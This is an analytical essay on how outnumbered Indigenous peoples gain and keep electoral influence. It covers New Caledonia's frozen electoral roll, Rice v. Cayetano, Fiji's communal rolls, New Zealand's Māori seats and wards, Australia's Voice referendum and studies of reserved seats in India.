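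Numbers did matter. MAS could win outright because its core supporters were a large part of the country, and no party of a people that makes up 5 per cent of the population could do that. But the Indigenous share in the census fell by less than three points between 2012 and 2024, far too little to explain the party's collapse.

### What has to be added to numbers

Bolivia's peasants had unions from the 1950s, but those unions answered to the government, which could largely take their members' votes for granted. MAS later gave Indigenous Bolivians a party that could govern alone. A people with a seventh of the votes cannot govern alone and has to bargain with other parties.

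Shared identity determines how many people the organisation can reach. A tribal government can talk to its own citizens, but many of the millions who first ticked the American Indian box in 2020 belong to no tribe and may not think of themselves as Native when they vote, so the 9.7 million figure is a poor guide to the size of the Native vote. In New Zealand, by contrast, RNZ reported a clear spike in Māori enrolments after a protest march to Parliament in late 2024 against a bill to redefine the principles of the Treaty.

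The Māori figures give a sense of how much organisation can add. With 14 per cent of the votes and an 80 to 20 split, Māori voters give the side they favour a lead of 8.4 percentage points across the whole electorate. The population growth expected by 2038 would raise that to 9.6 points. A campaign could achieve about the same lead at the next election, without population growth, by moving the split to 84 to 16.

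## Who may vote, and who can change the rules

A people's share of the votes depends partly on who else may vote. Immigration can reduce that share gradually, and a law that gives newcomers the vote can reduce it at once. Some outnumbered peoples have therefore wanted a closed electorate, which limits voting by descent or length of residence so that newcomers cannot outvote them. (If AI systems could otherwise vote, a rule that only humans may vote would be another example.) But a closed electorate, like a reserved seat, exists only in law, so its value depends on who can amend or abolish it.

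### New Caledonia's frozen roll

New Caledonia is a French territory in the Pacific with about 270,000 people. The indigenous Kanak make up about 41 per cent of the population and people of European origin 24 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New Caledonia loyalists emerge largest bloc after election, lack majority*. In the 1950s, the Kanak were still about half of the population. In 1972, during a nickel boom, the French prime minister Pierre Messmer wrote to a colleague in favour of settling more French citizens there. He argued that, in the long run, France would avoid indigenous nationalism only if people from outside the Pacific became the majority.

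Supporters and opponents of independence in New Caledonia came close to civil war in the 1980s. In the Nouméa Accord of 1998, the French state, the independence movement and the loyalists, who want to stay French, agreed on a gradual transfer of powers followed by up to three referendums on independence. They also restricted the vote for local institutions to long-established residents. These voters choose three provincial assemblies, which supply the 54 members of the Congress. The Congress passes local laws and elects the territory's government. French citizens who don't qualify can still vote in national and municipal elections.

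The Accord was unclear about whether newcomers could ever join the provincial roll. On the open reading, anyone could vote after ten years' residence, so a person who arrived in 2001 would qualify in 2011. On the closed reading, only people who had arrived by 1998 and their children could ever qualify. Canayer (2026) traces the dispute in *Proposition de loi organique portant intégration des natifs dans le corps électoral*, a report for the French Senate. France's Constitutional Council chose the open reading in 1999 because it was closer to the ordinary principle of equal suffrage. The French parliament overruled the Council in 2007 by writing the closed reading into the Constitution, a change known as the freeze.

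| | On the provincial roll | Excluded from it | Excluded, as a share of the general roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 108,441 | 8,738 | 7.5% |
| 2009 | 135,250 | 18,208 | 11.9% |
| 2019 | 169,635 | 40,957 | 19.4% |
| April 2026 | 181,188 | 37,492 | 17.1% |

Kanak supporters of the freeze see it as France's side of a bargain. They accepted that people who had already settled in the territory would help decide its future, and in return France would stop adding voters until that decision was made. The main independence coalition, the FLNKS, calls the voting rules "the heart of the Nouméa Accord" (Decloitre, 2026, *New Caledonia provincial elections set for June but voter roll changes face criticism*). Without some such limit, the state that colonised the territory could keep sending citizens there until they outvoted the people seeking independence, and Messmer's letter gives reason to take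 this fear seriously.

The excluded residents also have a strong case. A French citizen who arrived in 1999 has lived under the Congress's laws for 27 years without a vote for its members. Until 2026, many adults born in the territory couldn't vote for them either, because their parents had arrived too late. In DNC's *Avis favorable d’un Congrès en bout de course*, loyalist leader Virginie Ruffenach asked what other country stops its own children from choosing their local representatives. Loyalists also argue that the restriction belonged to a transition that ended when voters rejected independence in 2018, 2020 and 2021. The independence parties don't accept the 2021 result. They had asked France to delay that vote during a Covid outbreak and a period of Kanak mourning, and they boycotted it when France refused.

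A rough calculation shows how the Kanak share of the provincial roll depends on who is admitted. Kanak made up about 46 per cent of the roll for the 2018 referendum. If their share of the provincial roll was the same in April 2026, admitting the 10,575 excluded voters born in the territory would have left it almost unchanged, at 45.6 per cent, because 4,145 of them have Kanak customary status. Adding the 13,790 people whom Devpolicy Blog's *After Bougival* (2026) counts as having ten years' residence would have cut it to about 42.6 per cent. If everyone on the general roll could have voted, it would have been about 40 per cent.

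### The 2024 riots and the 2026 compromise

In 2024 the French government tried to open the roll to everyone born in the territory and every French citizen with ten years' unbroken residence. Riots broke out in Nouméa, the capital, in May as the National Assembly was debating the constitutional bill. Boursorama's *Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026) reports 14 deaths and more than two billion euros of damage, which is over 7,000 euros for each inhabitant. Both chambers had passed the bill separately, but the government abandoned it without holding the final vote required at a joint sitting.

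A broader deal also failed. In July 2025 negotiators at Bougival, near Paris, drafted an agreement for a "State of New Caledonia" within the French Republic, with its own nationality and a wider electorate. The FLNKS rejected it. On 2 April 2026 Emmanuel Tjibaou, a pro-independence member of the National Assembly, moved to reject the resulting constitutional bill without debate. According to Devpolicy Blog, the motion passed by 190 votes to 107, with support from both the left and the far right.

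The government then backed a much smaller change that added only the 10,575 excluded people born in the territory. It used an organic law, which ranks below the Constitution and is easier to pass than an amendment. *France : le Parlement adopte l’élargissement du corps électoral en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (El Baghouani, 2026) reports that the National Assembly approved it on 20 May by 386 votes to 127. New Caledonia's Congress had supported it in an advisory vote, by 25 to 14 with 13 abstentions. The loyalist group that abstained wanted more people added. Both chambers in Paris refused to add about 1,700 spouses of qualified voters. Philippe Gomès, who leads a moderate anti-independence party, told Canayer that including them might cause "a new insurrection".

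The FLNKS group voted against the law despite having few objections to the voters being added. According to an Assemblée nationale committee record, Tjibaou told his colleagues that the FLNKS had already accepted the proposal and that agreement on a wider roll was possible. In the May debates, he opposed France changing the roll "without the agreement of the colonised people" (Decloitre, 2026, *French Constitutional Council approves changes to New Caledonia’s electoral roll*). Even if the added voters barely affect the balance, letting Paris change the roll alone would leave the colonised people with less ground to object if Paris later made a harmful change.

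The Constitutional Council upheld the law on 28 May. It reasoned that birth in the territory is a sign of long-term establishment there and that the other restrictions remained in place. This reasoning would be hard to extend to recent arrivals, so the ruling weakens the freeze without removing it.

At the election on 28 June, pro-independence parties won 26 of the 54 seats and the loyalists 24. The other four went to Éveil océanien, a party founded to represent migrants from the French islands of Wallis and Futuna. It joined the loyalists in July, giving them a majority of 28 seats, according to Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Congrès : une nouvelle majorité à l’épreuve des réformes* (2026). The independence parties were two seats short of a majority. Three percentage points of the vote are worth between one and two seats, so modest changes to the roll could decide who governs. The allocation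 of seats also helps the Kanak, because the mostly loyalist South has almost three-quarters of the population but only 32 of the 54 seats.

The parties have suspended talks on the territory's status until after France's 2027 presidential election. DNC's *La ministre répond à Emmanuel Tjibaou* reports that the overseas minister, Naïma Moutchou, said on 24 November that she had no mandate to organise a break with France. She also proposed further changes to the organic law.

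### Closing an electorate by ancestry

New Caledonia's rule depends on when a family arrived, so a European family that settled early enough qualifies just as a Kanak family does. This probably helped the rule in court. In *Py v. France* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a ten-year residence requirement for voting in Congress elections because of the territory's violent history and transitional status. The freeze came two years later, so the ruling did not cover it, and loyalists have talked of challenging it before the same court.

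Hawaii tried to limit an electorate by ancestry. In 1978 it created the Office of Hawaiian Affairs, a state agency that manages money and programmes for Native Hawaiians. Only descendants of people who had lived in the islands in 1778, the year James Cook arrived, could elect its trustees. Harold Rice, a white rancher from a family that had lived there since the nineteenth century, sued for the right to vote.

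In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000) the US Supreme Court ruled for Rice by seven votes to two under the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny the vote because of race. Hawaii argued that its voters resembled the members of a tribe, which American law treats as a political group, not a racial one. It also argued that the trustees served only Native Hawaiians, who should therefore choose them. Justice Anthony Kennedy answered that "ancestry can be a proxy for race" and that Hawaii had used it for that purpose. A tribe can limit its elections to its own members because it is a separate government, but the trustees were state officials. He also rejected the assumption that people of one ancestry were better qualified than others to vote on certain matters. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought the rule a fair way to meet obligations to a people whose kingdom Americans had helped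 to overthrow in 1893.

All of Hawaii's voters now elect the trustees, and Native Hawaiians are a minority of those voters. Guam had planned a vote on its future relationship with the United States, open only to "native inhabitants" and their descendants. In 2019 a federal appeals court applied *Rice* and struck the vote down, even though it was much closer to a New Caledonian referendum than to the election of trustees. Under American law, an indigenous people can generally have a closed electorate only if it has its own government, and that government can decide only matters within its powers.

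### Fiji's communal rolls and coups

Britain brought about 60,000 Indian labourers to Fiji between 1879 and 1916, and by the 1940s their descendants outnumbered indigenous Fijians. Fiji let both groups vote but put them on separate communal rolls, where people vote for members from their own ethnic group. The 1970 constitution gave each group 22 of the 52 seats in the lower house, with some filled by communal rolls and some by all voters. The other eight seats went to smaller communities. In the Senate, nominees of the Great Council of Chiefs could block changes to indigenous land law.

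Indigenous politicians led the government until April 1987, when a coalition that relied mainly on Indo-Fijian votes won the election. Its prime minister, Timoci Bavadra, was himself indigenous, but Lieutenant Colonel Sitiveni Rabuka overthrew him a month later in the name of indigenous rights. A new constitution in 1990 gave indigenous Fijians 37 of 70 seats and reserved the office of prime minister for them. A less restrictive constitution followed in 1997. Mahendra Chaudhry became the first Indo-Fijian prime minister in 1999, but gunmen seized Parliament the next year and brought down his government.

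The communal rolls limited Indo-Fijian representation but could not keep indigenous Fijians united. Whenever enough indigenous Fijians voted with or for the other side, power could change hands, and coups undid the result in 1987 and 2000. The coups also drove many Indo-Fijians abroad. Their share of the population fell from almost half in 1986 to under two-fifths in 2007, which gave indigenous Fijians a secure majority that the rolls had never provided.

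In 2006 the head of Fiji's armed forces, Frank Bainimarama, overthrew an indigenous-led government that he accused of ethnic favouritism. His 2013 constitution abolished the communal rolls. Fiji is therefore a poor model for any group that wants electoral protection, because indigenous control depended on the army's support, which its commanders withdrew.

### Abolishing the Māori seats with an ordinary law

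An entrenched law can be changed only by more than an ordinary majority. New Zealand has no written constitution that overrides ordinary statutes, but section 268 of the Electoral Act 1993 entrenches several electoral provisions. Parliament can change them only with the votes of three-quarters of all its members or a majority in a referendum. The entrenched provisions include the voting age and the method of drawing general electorates, but not section 45, which creates the Māori electorates. In the 130-seat Parliament elected in 2026, it would take 98 votes to remove one of the South Island's 16 guaranteed seats, but only 66 to abolish all seven Māori seats, even if every member voted.

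New Zealand First campaigned in 2026 for a binding referendum on the Māori seats and has a bill ready, according to a policy guide from Te Ao Māori News (2026). ACT had wanted to avoid a public vote. *NZ First accused of race baiting for campaigning on referendum to scrap Māori seats* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) reports that in February ACT's deputy leader, Brooke van Velden, asked why the government should not abolish the seats "just through an act of Parliament". After the election, ACT's leader, David Seymour, said his party might seek a binding referendum, perhaps in November 2027, so that the result could apply to the 2029 election.

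In Te Ao Māori News' *ACT eyes referendum on abolishing Māori seats in coalition talks* (2026), Seymour called the Māori seats the "proximal cause" of the overhang but conceded that abolishing them would leave an underlying problem with MMP. Abolishing the seats would not have prevented National's overhang. Te Pāti Māori replied that the Crown would have no authority to govern if it abolished the seats, because they are one way it honours the Treaty. This is a claim about legitimacy, and no New Zealand court could strike down a repeal on that basis. Before the election, Luxon had promised a referendum on MMP. He would not rule out adding a question on the Māori seats, according to the Otago Daily Times' *MMP referendum*.

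A bill from the Green MP Hūhana Lyndon would entrench the seats, and Te Pāti Māori also supports entrenchment. Under Parliament's rules, an entrenching clause must pass by the same majority it would require of later parliaments, so a three-quarters rule would need 98 votes. National has 40 of the 130 members and the other parties have 90 between them, so that rule cannot pass without some National votes.

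Abolition also lacks a majority for now. National, ACT and New Zealand First have 65 votes, enough only for a tie, which defeats a bill. They would need support from Opportunity, which *Election 2026* (McRoberts, 2026) listed before the election as an opponent of abolition. Te Pāti Māori's overhang therefore helps protect the seats that produced it, though a successful recount for National would remove this protection.

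The result of a referendum would depend mainly on how other New Zealanders voted. Suppose Māori cast 14 per cent of the votes, and 90 per cent of those votes were to keep the seats. The seats would survive only if at least 43.5 per cent of everyone else also voted to keep them.

### Majorities asked to decide

New Zealand has already held votes of this kind on Māori wards, which are seats on local councils elected by people on the Māori roll. From 2002 a council could create them, but 5 per cent of local electors could demand a binding poll, and voters rejected nearly every ward put to them. Parliament abolished these polls in 2021, and dozens of councils then created wards. In 2024 the National-led government restored the polls and told councils that had created wards without a poll to drop them or hold one. All local electors could vote in the polls, and most of them were not Māori. Rural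 wards, which also guarantee seats to a minority, are not subject to these polls.

In October 2025, 42 councils held polls on whether to keep the wards. Voters kept them in 17 councils and removed them in 25, with effect from the 2028 local elections. Majorities in places such as Wellington and Palmerston North chose to keep the protection, which few had done under the earlier rules. Still, most of the wards that faced a vote lasted only one or two terms.

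Australia's referendum of October 2023 shows how hard it can be for a small Indigenous population to win constitutional protection. Voters rejected a proposal to write into the Constitution an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Voice, a body that could make representations to Parliament and the government. Supporters wanted it in the Constitution partly because Parliament had created an elected Indigenous commission, ATSIC, in 1990 and abolished it in 2005 by ordinary law. Even with constitutional status, the Voice would have had no veto, and Parliament would have controlled its membership and powers.

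An Australian constitutional amendment needs a national majority and a majority in at least four of the six states. The Voice got 39.9 per cent nationally and lost in every state. Support was much higher in the remote communities where most voters are Indigenous. In Lingiari, the electorate that covers nearly all of the Northern Territory outside Darwin, almost three-quarters of the votes taken by mobile polling teams in remote communities were for Yes. Support was about 92 per cent at Wadeye and 84 per cent on the Tiwi Islands. Turnout in such places was low, and the results are little guide to how the majority of Indigenous Australians, who live in towns and cities, voted. Still, they make it unlikely that the proposal failed because Indigenous Australians didn't want it.

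Even unanimous Indigenous support would hardly have changed the result. If Indigenous Australians cast 3 per cent of the votes, at least 48.5 per cent of other voters still had to vote in favour to produce a national majority.

### What a revocable protection is worth

These votes suggest that if an ordinary majority can repeal a protection, and the protected people are too few to prevent it, the protection lasts only as long as the majority leaves it alone. It is therefore weakest when the people most need it, because a majority willing to harm them is also likely to be willing to repeal the protection. The government can also reduce the value of the Māori seats without abolishing them, as its bill to delay the next boundary review shows.

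The Māori seats have outlasted their intended five years by more than a century and a half, but for most of that time their survival was not a great test of the majority's restraint. While the number of seats was fixed at four, a majority that wanted to limit Māori influence had little reason to object to them. The more relevant record is the eleven parliaments, up to 2026, since the number of seats began to follow the Māori roll. If each parliament had had a one in ten chance of abolishing the seats, the seats would still have had about a 31 per cent chance of surviving all eleven, so their survival doesn't prove that the risk is small.

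National went into the 2008 election intending to abolish the Māori seats, but gave this up in its agreement with the Māori Party. Three years later ACT tried to add a question on the seats to a referendum on MMP, and the Otago Daily Times reports that the same agreement prevented it. The majority left the seats alone in these years partly in return for political support, which the seats had enabled Māori to offer. The party, now known as Te Pāti Māori, rules out working with National, so it cannot protect the seats in this way.

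Trying to scrap the seats could also provoke large protests. Willie Jackson of Labour predicts "hundreds of thousands out on the streets" if the government tries, in Te Ao Māori News' *Former Te Pāti Māori co-leader Te Ururoa Flavell slams ACT’s Māori seats referendum idea* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but the 2024 march against ACT's Treaty principles bill did draw tens of thousands of people, and MPs voted the bill down by 112 to 11 the following April. That precedent is imperfect because National had never promised to support the bill beyond its first vote, and New Zealand First, which helped to defeat it, wants the Māori seats gone. The government also restored the polls on Māori wards despite protests.

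Revocable protections therefore seem to have some value, even when the majority keeps them for reasons other than goodwill. A majority is usually several parties that need one another and would rather avoid a fight, so repeal has to be worth the trouble to enough of them at once. Putting a protection in the constitution raises the number who must agree. Because New Caledonia's freeze is part of the French Constitution, the 2024 bill still needed a final joint vote after both chambers had passed it, which gave the government time to back down after the riots. But the Kanak have no legal veto over the next amendment, and Fiji's constitutions did not stop soldiers who were willing to ignore them.

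## What the votes brought

Electoral protections matter only if votes and seats change what governments do, and it is hard to establish whether they do. A government may spend money on an Indigenous people because it needs their votes, because a court has ordered it to, or because most other voters approve. In places that elect many Indigenous members, the rest of the population may also be more sympathetic to Indigenous people. To separate these causes, researchers need places or years in which Indigenous representation changed for reasons unrelated to policy. The best examples come from India.

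### Reserved seats in India

India's Scheduled Tribes, roughly 8 per cent of the population, are peoples whom the state lists by their distinct culture, isolation and poverty. Many call themselves Adivasi, or original inhabitants. India is not a settler state, and its governments have not accepted that these peoples are more indigenous than other Indians. State assemblies reserve seats for the tribes in proportion to their numbers. Only a tribal candidate may stand in a reserved constituency, but everyone who lives there may vote. In New Zealand's Māori electorates, anyone may stand but only people on the Māori roll may vote.

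Reservation therefore changes who sits in the assembly without changing the electorate. If parties could bind their candidates to a programme, this would not affect policy, because parties would choose the programme that won the most votes and every member, tribal or not, would carry it out. If policy does change when the number of reserved seats rises, then promises made before the election don't fully bind the people elected, and it matters who holds the seat.

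Pande (2002), in *Can Mandated Political Representation Increase Policy Influence for Disadvantaged Minorities?*, tested this on 16 states between 1960 and 1992. Tribal populations change every year, but the number of reserved seats changes only at the first state election after officials have revised the seats from a new census. A state that votes soon after the revision gets its new tribal members years before a state that has just voted. Pande used these delays to estimate

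O = a + b + γR + δP + other controls,

where O is a policy outcome, R is the tribal share of seats and P is the tribal share of the population. The terms a and b allow for lasting differences between states and for events that affected the whole country in a given year. Because the equation holds P constant, γ measures the effect of more tribal legislators without more tribal voters.

When the tribal share of seats rose by one percentage point, the share of the state budget spent on tribal welfare also rose by roughly one point. This is a large effect, since the average state spent only 3 to 4 per cent of its budget on such welfare programmes, which paid for things like group housing and student hostels. Education's share of the budget fell by slightly less than 0.4 points. The Scheduled Castes, once called untouchables, also have reserved seats, but electing more legislators from those castes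 increased the number of reserved government jobs without increasing welfare spending. Pande attributes this difference to tribal people living closer together and having less schooling, which makes local projects worth more to them than job quotas.

Tribal numbers alone seem to have brought tribes no benefit. With seats held constant, a larger tribal population went with less redistribution, including less of the kind aimed at tribes. This estimate is less trustworthy than the one for seats because it doesn't rest on the same accidents of timing. Pande also looked at years when the majority party needed its tribal members to keep its majority. Education spending fell in those years, but tribal welfare spending depended more on one party dominating the assembly, which usually put more tribal members on the governing side. In these states, belonging to a secure majority may have helped more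 than being pivotal in a narrow one.

Chin and Prakash (2010), in *The Redistributive Effects of Political Reservation for Minorities*, used the same method to study poverty up to 2000. Raising the share of seats reserved for tribes by one percentage point reduced the rural poverty rate by 1.2 points and the overall rate by 1.1 points. Seats reserved for Scheduled Castes had no effect. The result held when Chin and Prakash looked only at the two years on either side of each change in seats.

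The estimate still looks too large if only tribal people benefited. In 2004–05 they were 8.6 per cent of India's population and 46 per cent of them were poor, so the tribal poor were about 4 per cent of all Indians. Two extra seats in an assembly of 200 would have had to lift more than a quarter of the tribal poor out of poverty to account for 1.1 per cent of the population. Either other poor people gained as well, which Chin and Prakash think likely in the cities, or the true effect is smaller. The estimate also relies on few changes in seat numbers, because India stopped updating them after 1976.

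Evidence from village councils is more detailed. A 1996 law reserves every council chair and at least half the council seats for tribal members in regions called Scheduled Areas. *Does Political Affirmative Action Work, and for Whom?* (Gulzar, Haas and Pasquale, 2020) compares 32,641 villages within ten kilometres of a boundary between these areas and the rest of the same state. The main outcome was days worked under a national programme that the councils help to run, which guarantees rural households 100 days of paid work a year. In 2013 tribal workers got 24.1 per cent more days of work on the Scheduled side of the boundary. People outside both the tribes and the Scheduled Castes got 12.5 per cent fewer, while Scheduled Caste workers got about the same. The total amount of work hardly differed, so the councils had shared it out differently. Tribal workers gained most where they were a small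 part of the local population and presumably had little bargaining power before.

The law seems to have affected forests too. *Representation and Forest Conservation* (Gulzar, Lal and Pasquale, 2023) uses satellite data to compare changes inside and outside the Scheduled Areas after the first council elections. The reserved councils raised tree canopy by about 3 per cent in an average year. They also reduced forest loss by about 0.07 hectares per village, roughly half the average loss. Elected councils without the tribal quota had no such effect, and a 2006 law that gave forest dwellers legal rights to the land had no measurable additional effect. The benefit was greatest near mines, where disputes over mining became more common after the elections. The paper concludes that the councils protected forests mainly by helping people organise protests against large mines.

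In *Can indigenous political representation improve forest conservation?*, Agarwal, Roy and Sharma (2026) found a different pattern in the state of Chhattisgarh. Between 2009 and 2019, forest cover was more likely to grow in villages with only a reserved assembly seat than in villages with no reservation, but less likely to grow in villages with only a reserved council. The researchers suspect that villagers' interests differ because a forest can also be a source of income. The satellite study is better evidence of cause because it follows the same places before and after the change, but its result may not hold in every state.

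Quotas for village chairs outside the Scheduled Areas rotate between villages and have a weaker record. EGAP's *Do Party Politics Undermine Ethnic Quotas?* describes research on one election cycle which implies that these quotas did little to reduce inequality. Gulzar and colleagues point out that a rotating quota gives a chair less reason to reward her own group than a permanent one, which lets her build a following.

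### How far the Indian results carry

The Scheduled Areas are weak evidence of what a minority can win in a national parliament, because a group that holds the chair and half the seats on a council nearly controls it. A better American comparison is San Juan County in Utah, where about half the residents are Native, most of them Navajo. After federal courts ordered new districts, voters elected the first Navajo majority on the three-member county commission in 2018. The next year, the commission withdrew the county's opposition to the Bears Ears National Monument, which five tribes had campaigned for.

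The assembly results are closer to the position of Māori, but Pande's model limits how far they apply. In that model, reserved seats have no effect if parties can commit their members to a programme, or if the majority of legislators decides without bargaining with the rest. New Zealand's parties control their members' votes tightly. Indian states could also direct money to places where tribal people lived, whereas Māori and Native Americans mostly live among other people.

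Some evidence from a rich country suggests that votes can bring money without reserved seats. Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington found in *Valuing the Vote* (2014) that state funds shifted towards counties with more Black residents after the Voting Rights Act ended literacy tests in the American South. But Black voters were a large part of the electorate in many of these counties, so the result is weak evidence about a group with 3 per cent of the vote.

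### The foreshore and seabed

New Zealand has no natural experiment of this kind, but its parliamentary votes show when Māori members could have changed a result. In 2003 the Court of Appeal ruled that the Māori Land Court could hear tribes' claims to customary ownership of parts of the foreshore and seabed, but it didn't decide whether any tribe owned them. Helen Clark's Labour government nevertheless promised within days to legislate, citing public access to beaches. Early in 2004 National's leader, Don Brash, attacked what he called special treatment for Māori, and his party rose sharply in the polls. Thousands marched to Parliament that May to oppose Labour's bill.

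Parliament passed the bill in November by 66 votes to 54, with the support of New Zealand First. Labour had won all seven Māori seats in 2002 and still held six after Tariana Turia left. If those six members had voted against the bill, it would have failed on a 60–60 tie. They voted for it, although most politically active Māori opposed it. Labour's Māori members were in the same position as a captured bloc of voters, because National opposed the bill as too generous to Māori, and defeating Labour's version might have led to something worse.

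Māori voters punished Labour by electing members of the new Māori Party, which obtained a review of the Act in its 2008 agreement with National. Parliament passed a replacement in March 2011 by 63 votes to 56. ACT opposed the bill, so National needed the Māori Party's four votes. If those four members had voted against it, the bill would have lost by 59 to 60.

The 2011 Act ended Crown ownership and let tribes go to court again. But it required a group to show that it had exclusively used and occupied an area since 1840 without substantial interruption. Many Māori thought this was little better than the old law. Hone Harawira, one of the party's five members, left over the bill and founded the Mana Party. The party had used its seats to win back the right to a hearing, but a later majority could tighten the terms. In 2025 the National-led coalition did so by passing an amendment that made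 the test harder to meet.

### Bargains with National

The Māori Party's most lasting gain was probably Whānau Ora, a programme that Turia launched as a minister in 2010. It pays organisations, most of them Māori, to help whole families with health, housing, schooling and work together, instead of sending each problem to a different agency. Its first budget was $134 million over four years. In 2015, New Zealand's Auditor-General found that the programme had helped many families, but that officials had never explained its aims clearly and nearly a third of the spending had gone on administration, including research and evaluation. Labour kept the programme after 2017, and so did the coalition that followed. Te Ao Māori News lists that coalition's Whānau Ora minister, Tama Potaka, among the Māori ministers.

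The extent of the Māori Party's leverage was clearer in a 2012 dispute over National's plan to sell up to 49 per cent of several state-owned power companies. The existing law on state companies barred the Crown from acting inconsistently with the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, and ministers considered leaving that clause out of the new law. The Māori Party threatened to end its agreement with the government, and National kept the clause. The Māori Party also opposed the sales, but Parliament approved them by 61 votes to 60.

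National could concede the clause with little sacrifice, but the sales were central to its budget plans, so C was small for the clause and large for the sales. The government didn't need the party's three votes, but losing an ally would have been embarrassing. This kind of leverage wins concessions that a government doesn't much mind making.

In return, the party's agreements required it to support National's budgets, including the one in 2010 that raised the sales tax from 12.5 to 15 per cent. The increase fell heavily on poorer households. The programmes mostly survived the party's defeat in 2017, but many of its voters evidently thought it had given up too much to get them.

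### Thirty-four Māori members and a hostile programme

The Parliament elected in 2023 had 34 Māori members, a record at the time and about 28 per cent of the House, according to Te Ao Māori News. Yet during the term the National-led coalition undid policies that most Māori parties supported. It abolished the Māori Health Authority, which Labour had set up in 2022 to plan and fund Māori health services. It repealed a section of child welfare law that required the responsible ministry to work with tribes and reduce inequalities for Māori children. It also restored local polls on Māori wards.

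Thirteen of the 34 sat on the government side. Six were in cabinet at the end of the term, including David Seymour and Winston Peters. The coalition had 68 of the 123 seats, so seven of the thirteen could have defeated any of these laws by voting with the opposition. By that count they were as pivotal as Labour's six Māori members had been in 2004.

None of the thirteen held a Māori electorate. They were elected from party lists or in general electorates where most voters weren't Māori, and many of them believed in the programme. Karen Chhour, the ACT minister who repealed the child welfare section, is Māori and grew up partly in state care. She argued that the section had led officials to put a child's ancestry before the child's safety. Her position is a failure of Māori representation only if Māori ought to agree with one another, which supporters of the seats would hardly accept. But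 voters on the Māori roll had elected other members, who could not stop the repeal.

In India, by contrast, policy changed when tribal members held more seats, even though many of their voters were not tribal. Party discipline may explain the difference, or tribal members in India may have wanted similar things. Either way, the number of Māori in Parliament is a poor measure of Māori influence. *Meet the nine new Māori MPs entering parliament* (Rātana, 2026) counted 36 Māori MPs on the preliminary results of the 2026 election, including only five of National's 42 MPs.

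### What American senators did

The American evidence is weaker because no rule changes the number of Native voters or legislators at times that would help researchers isolate their effect. States with many Native voters also have reservations and treaties that would occupy their senators anyway. Kirsten Matoy Carlson's *Congress and Indians* (2015) identified thousands of bills on Native affairs between 1975 and 2013, but a count of bills can't separate the effect of Native votes from that of reservations.

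Some narrowly elected senators acted on tribal priorities. Heidi Heitkamp's first bill, introduced in 2013, created a commission on Native children and became law in 2016. She later wrote Savanna's Act to improve how police record and investigate cases of missing and murdered Native people. The bill, named after Savanna LaFontaine-Greywind, a murdered Spirit Lake woman, passed the Senate just before Heitkamp left office but stalled in the House. Lisa Murkowski and Catherine Cortez Masto revived it, and it became law in 2020. Jon Tester spent more than a decade pressing for federal recognition of Montana's Little Shell Tribe, which Congress granted in 2019.

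These examples fit the idea that senators help the voters who elected them, but Montana's Republican senator, Steve Daines, also backed the Little Shell, and he depended much less on reservation votes. And in 2013, less than three years after Alaska Natives helped save her seat, Murkowski secured a clause that excluded nearly all Alaska tribes from a new power to prosecute non-Native people for domestic violence. Native groups objected, and Congress repealed the clause the next year with her support. Alaska Natives' votes probably helped bring about the repeal.

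Federal relief money during the pandemic allows a rough comparison between the parties. In March 2020, under a Republican president and Senate and a Democratic House, tribal governments received $8 billion of a $150 billion fund for governments, or 5.3 per cent. A year later, when Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers, tribes received $20 billion of a $350 billion fund, or 5.7 per cent. The second law passed the Senate by 50 votes to 49, so Native voters in Montana and Arizona can claim some credit, along with many other groups. But the tribes gained mainly because the whole fund was larger, since their share hardly changed when the party most Native voters support took power.

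### A rival explanation

Perhaps courts, treaties, protest and tribal money produced most of these gains, and votes only ratified them. New Zealand's early Treaty settlements are strong evidence for this. In 1992 the Crown agreed to settle Māori fishing claims for about $170 million in cash and other assets, and in 1995 it settled the Waikato-Tainui tribe's claim over confiscated land for the same sum. The National Party was in government both times, and the opposition held every Māori seat. National was responding largely to court cases that Māori had won or might win. In the most important case, in 1987, the Court of Appeal stopped the government from transferring Crown land to state companies until it had protected Māori claims.

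But the judges in 1987 were enforcing the Treaty clause in a law on state companies that Parliament had passed the year before. Many of the claims had gone to the Waitangi Tribunal, a commission of inquiry. Parliament created it in 1975 at the urging of Matiu Rata, who held the Northern Māori seat, and in 1985 let it investigate grievances going back to 1840. The settlements didn't need Māori votes at the time, but the laws behind them came partly from the work of an MP in a Māori seat.

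The defeat of the Treaty Principles Bill in April 2025 looks like a victory for protest. ACT's bill would have put new principles of the Treaty into law if voters approved them in a referendum. Under these principles, the Treaty would have given Māori rights beyond those of other citizens only where a settlement provided for them. Police estimated that about 42,000 people protested at Parliament in November 2024. A parliamentary committee received some 300,000 submissions, about 90 per cent of them opposed. Only ACT's 11 members then voted for the bill.

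The order of events weakens this explanation. The 2023 coalition agreement committed National only to supporting the bill's early stages, and Luxon had confirmed before the march that it would go no further. The protests could have made it harder for him to change his mind, but they didn't cause the original decision. Māori votes in Parliament didn't defeat the bill either. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori had 55 of the 123 votes, so the bill would have passed if all three governing parties had backed it.

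Two other bills drew heavy opposition, as this one did. One was the Regulatory Standards Act, also an ACT measure, which set tests for good lawmaking that include property rights but not the Treaty.

| | Opposition outside Parliament | What the governing side had decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshore and Seabed Act, 2004 | A march of thousands; the Waitangi Tribunal found a breach of the Treaty | To pass it | Passed, 66–54 |
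| Treaty Principles Bill, 2025 | About 42,000 marchers and 300,000 submissions | To support only its early stages | Rejected, 112–11 |
| Regulatory Standards Act, 2025 | Well over 100,000 submissions, nearly all hostile | To pass it | Passed |

In all three cases, the result matched what the larger governing parties had already agreed. Three cases are too few to prove much, and governments may drop many plans before announcing them because they expect protests. Luxon called the Treaty Principles Bill divisive from early on, so fear of unrest could have shaped the 2023 agreement. But mass opposition doesn't seem to have stopped a bill once a majority had committed to passing it.

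Protest and seats also reinforced each other. When Parliament first debated the Treaty Principles Bill, Hana-Rawhiti Maipi-Clarke, the member for Hauraki-Waikato, tore up a copy and led a haka that halted the sitting. She could do this because voters on the Māori roll had elected her. The footage spread around the world while marchers were on their way to Wellington. Parliament later suspended her for a week and Te Pāti Māori's two leaders for three weeks.

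### What courts and money could do

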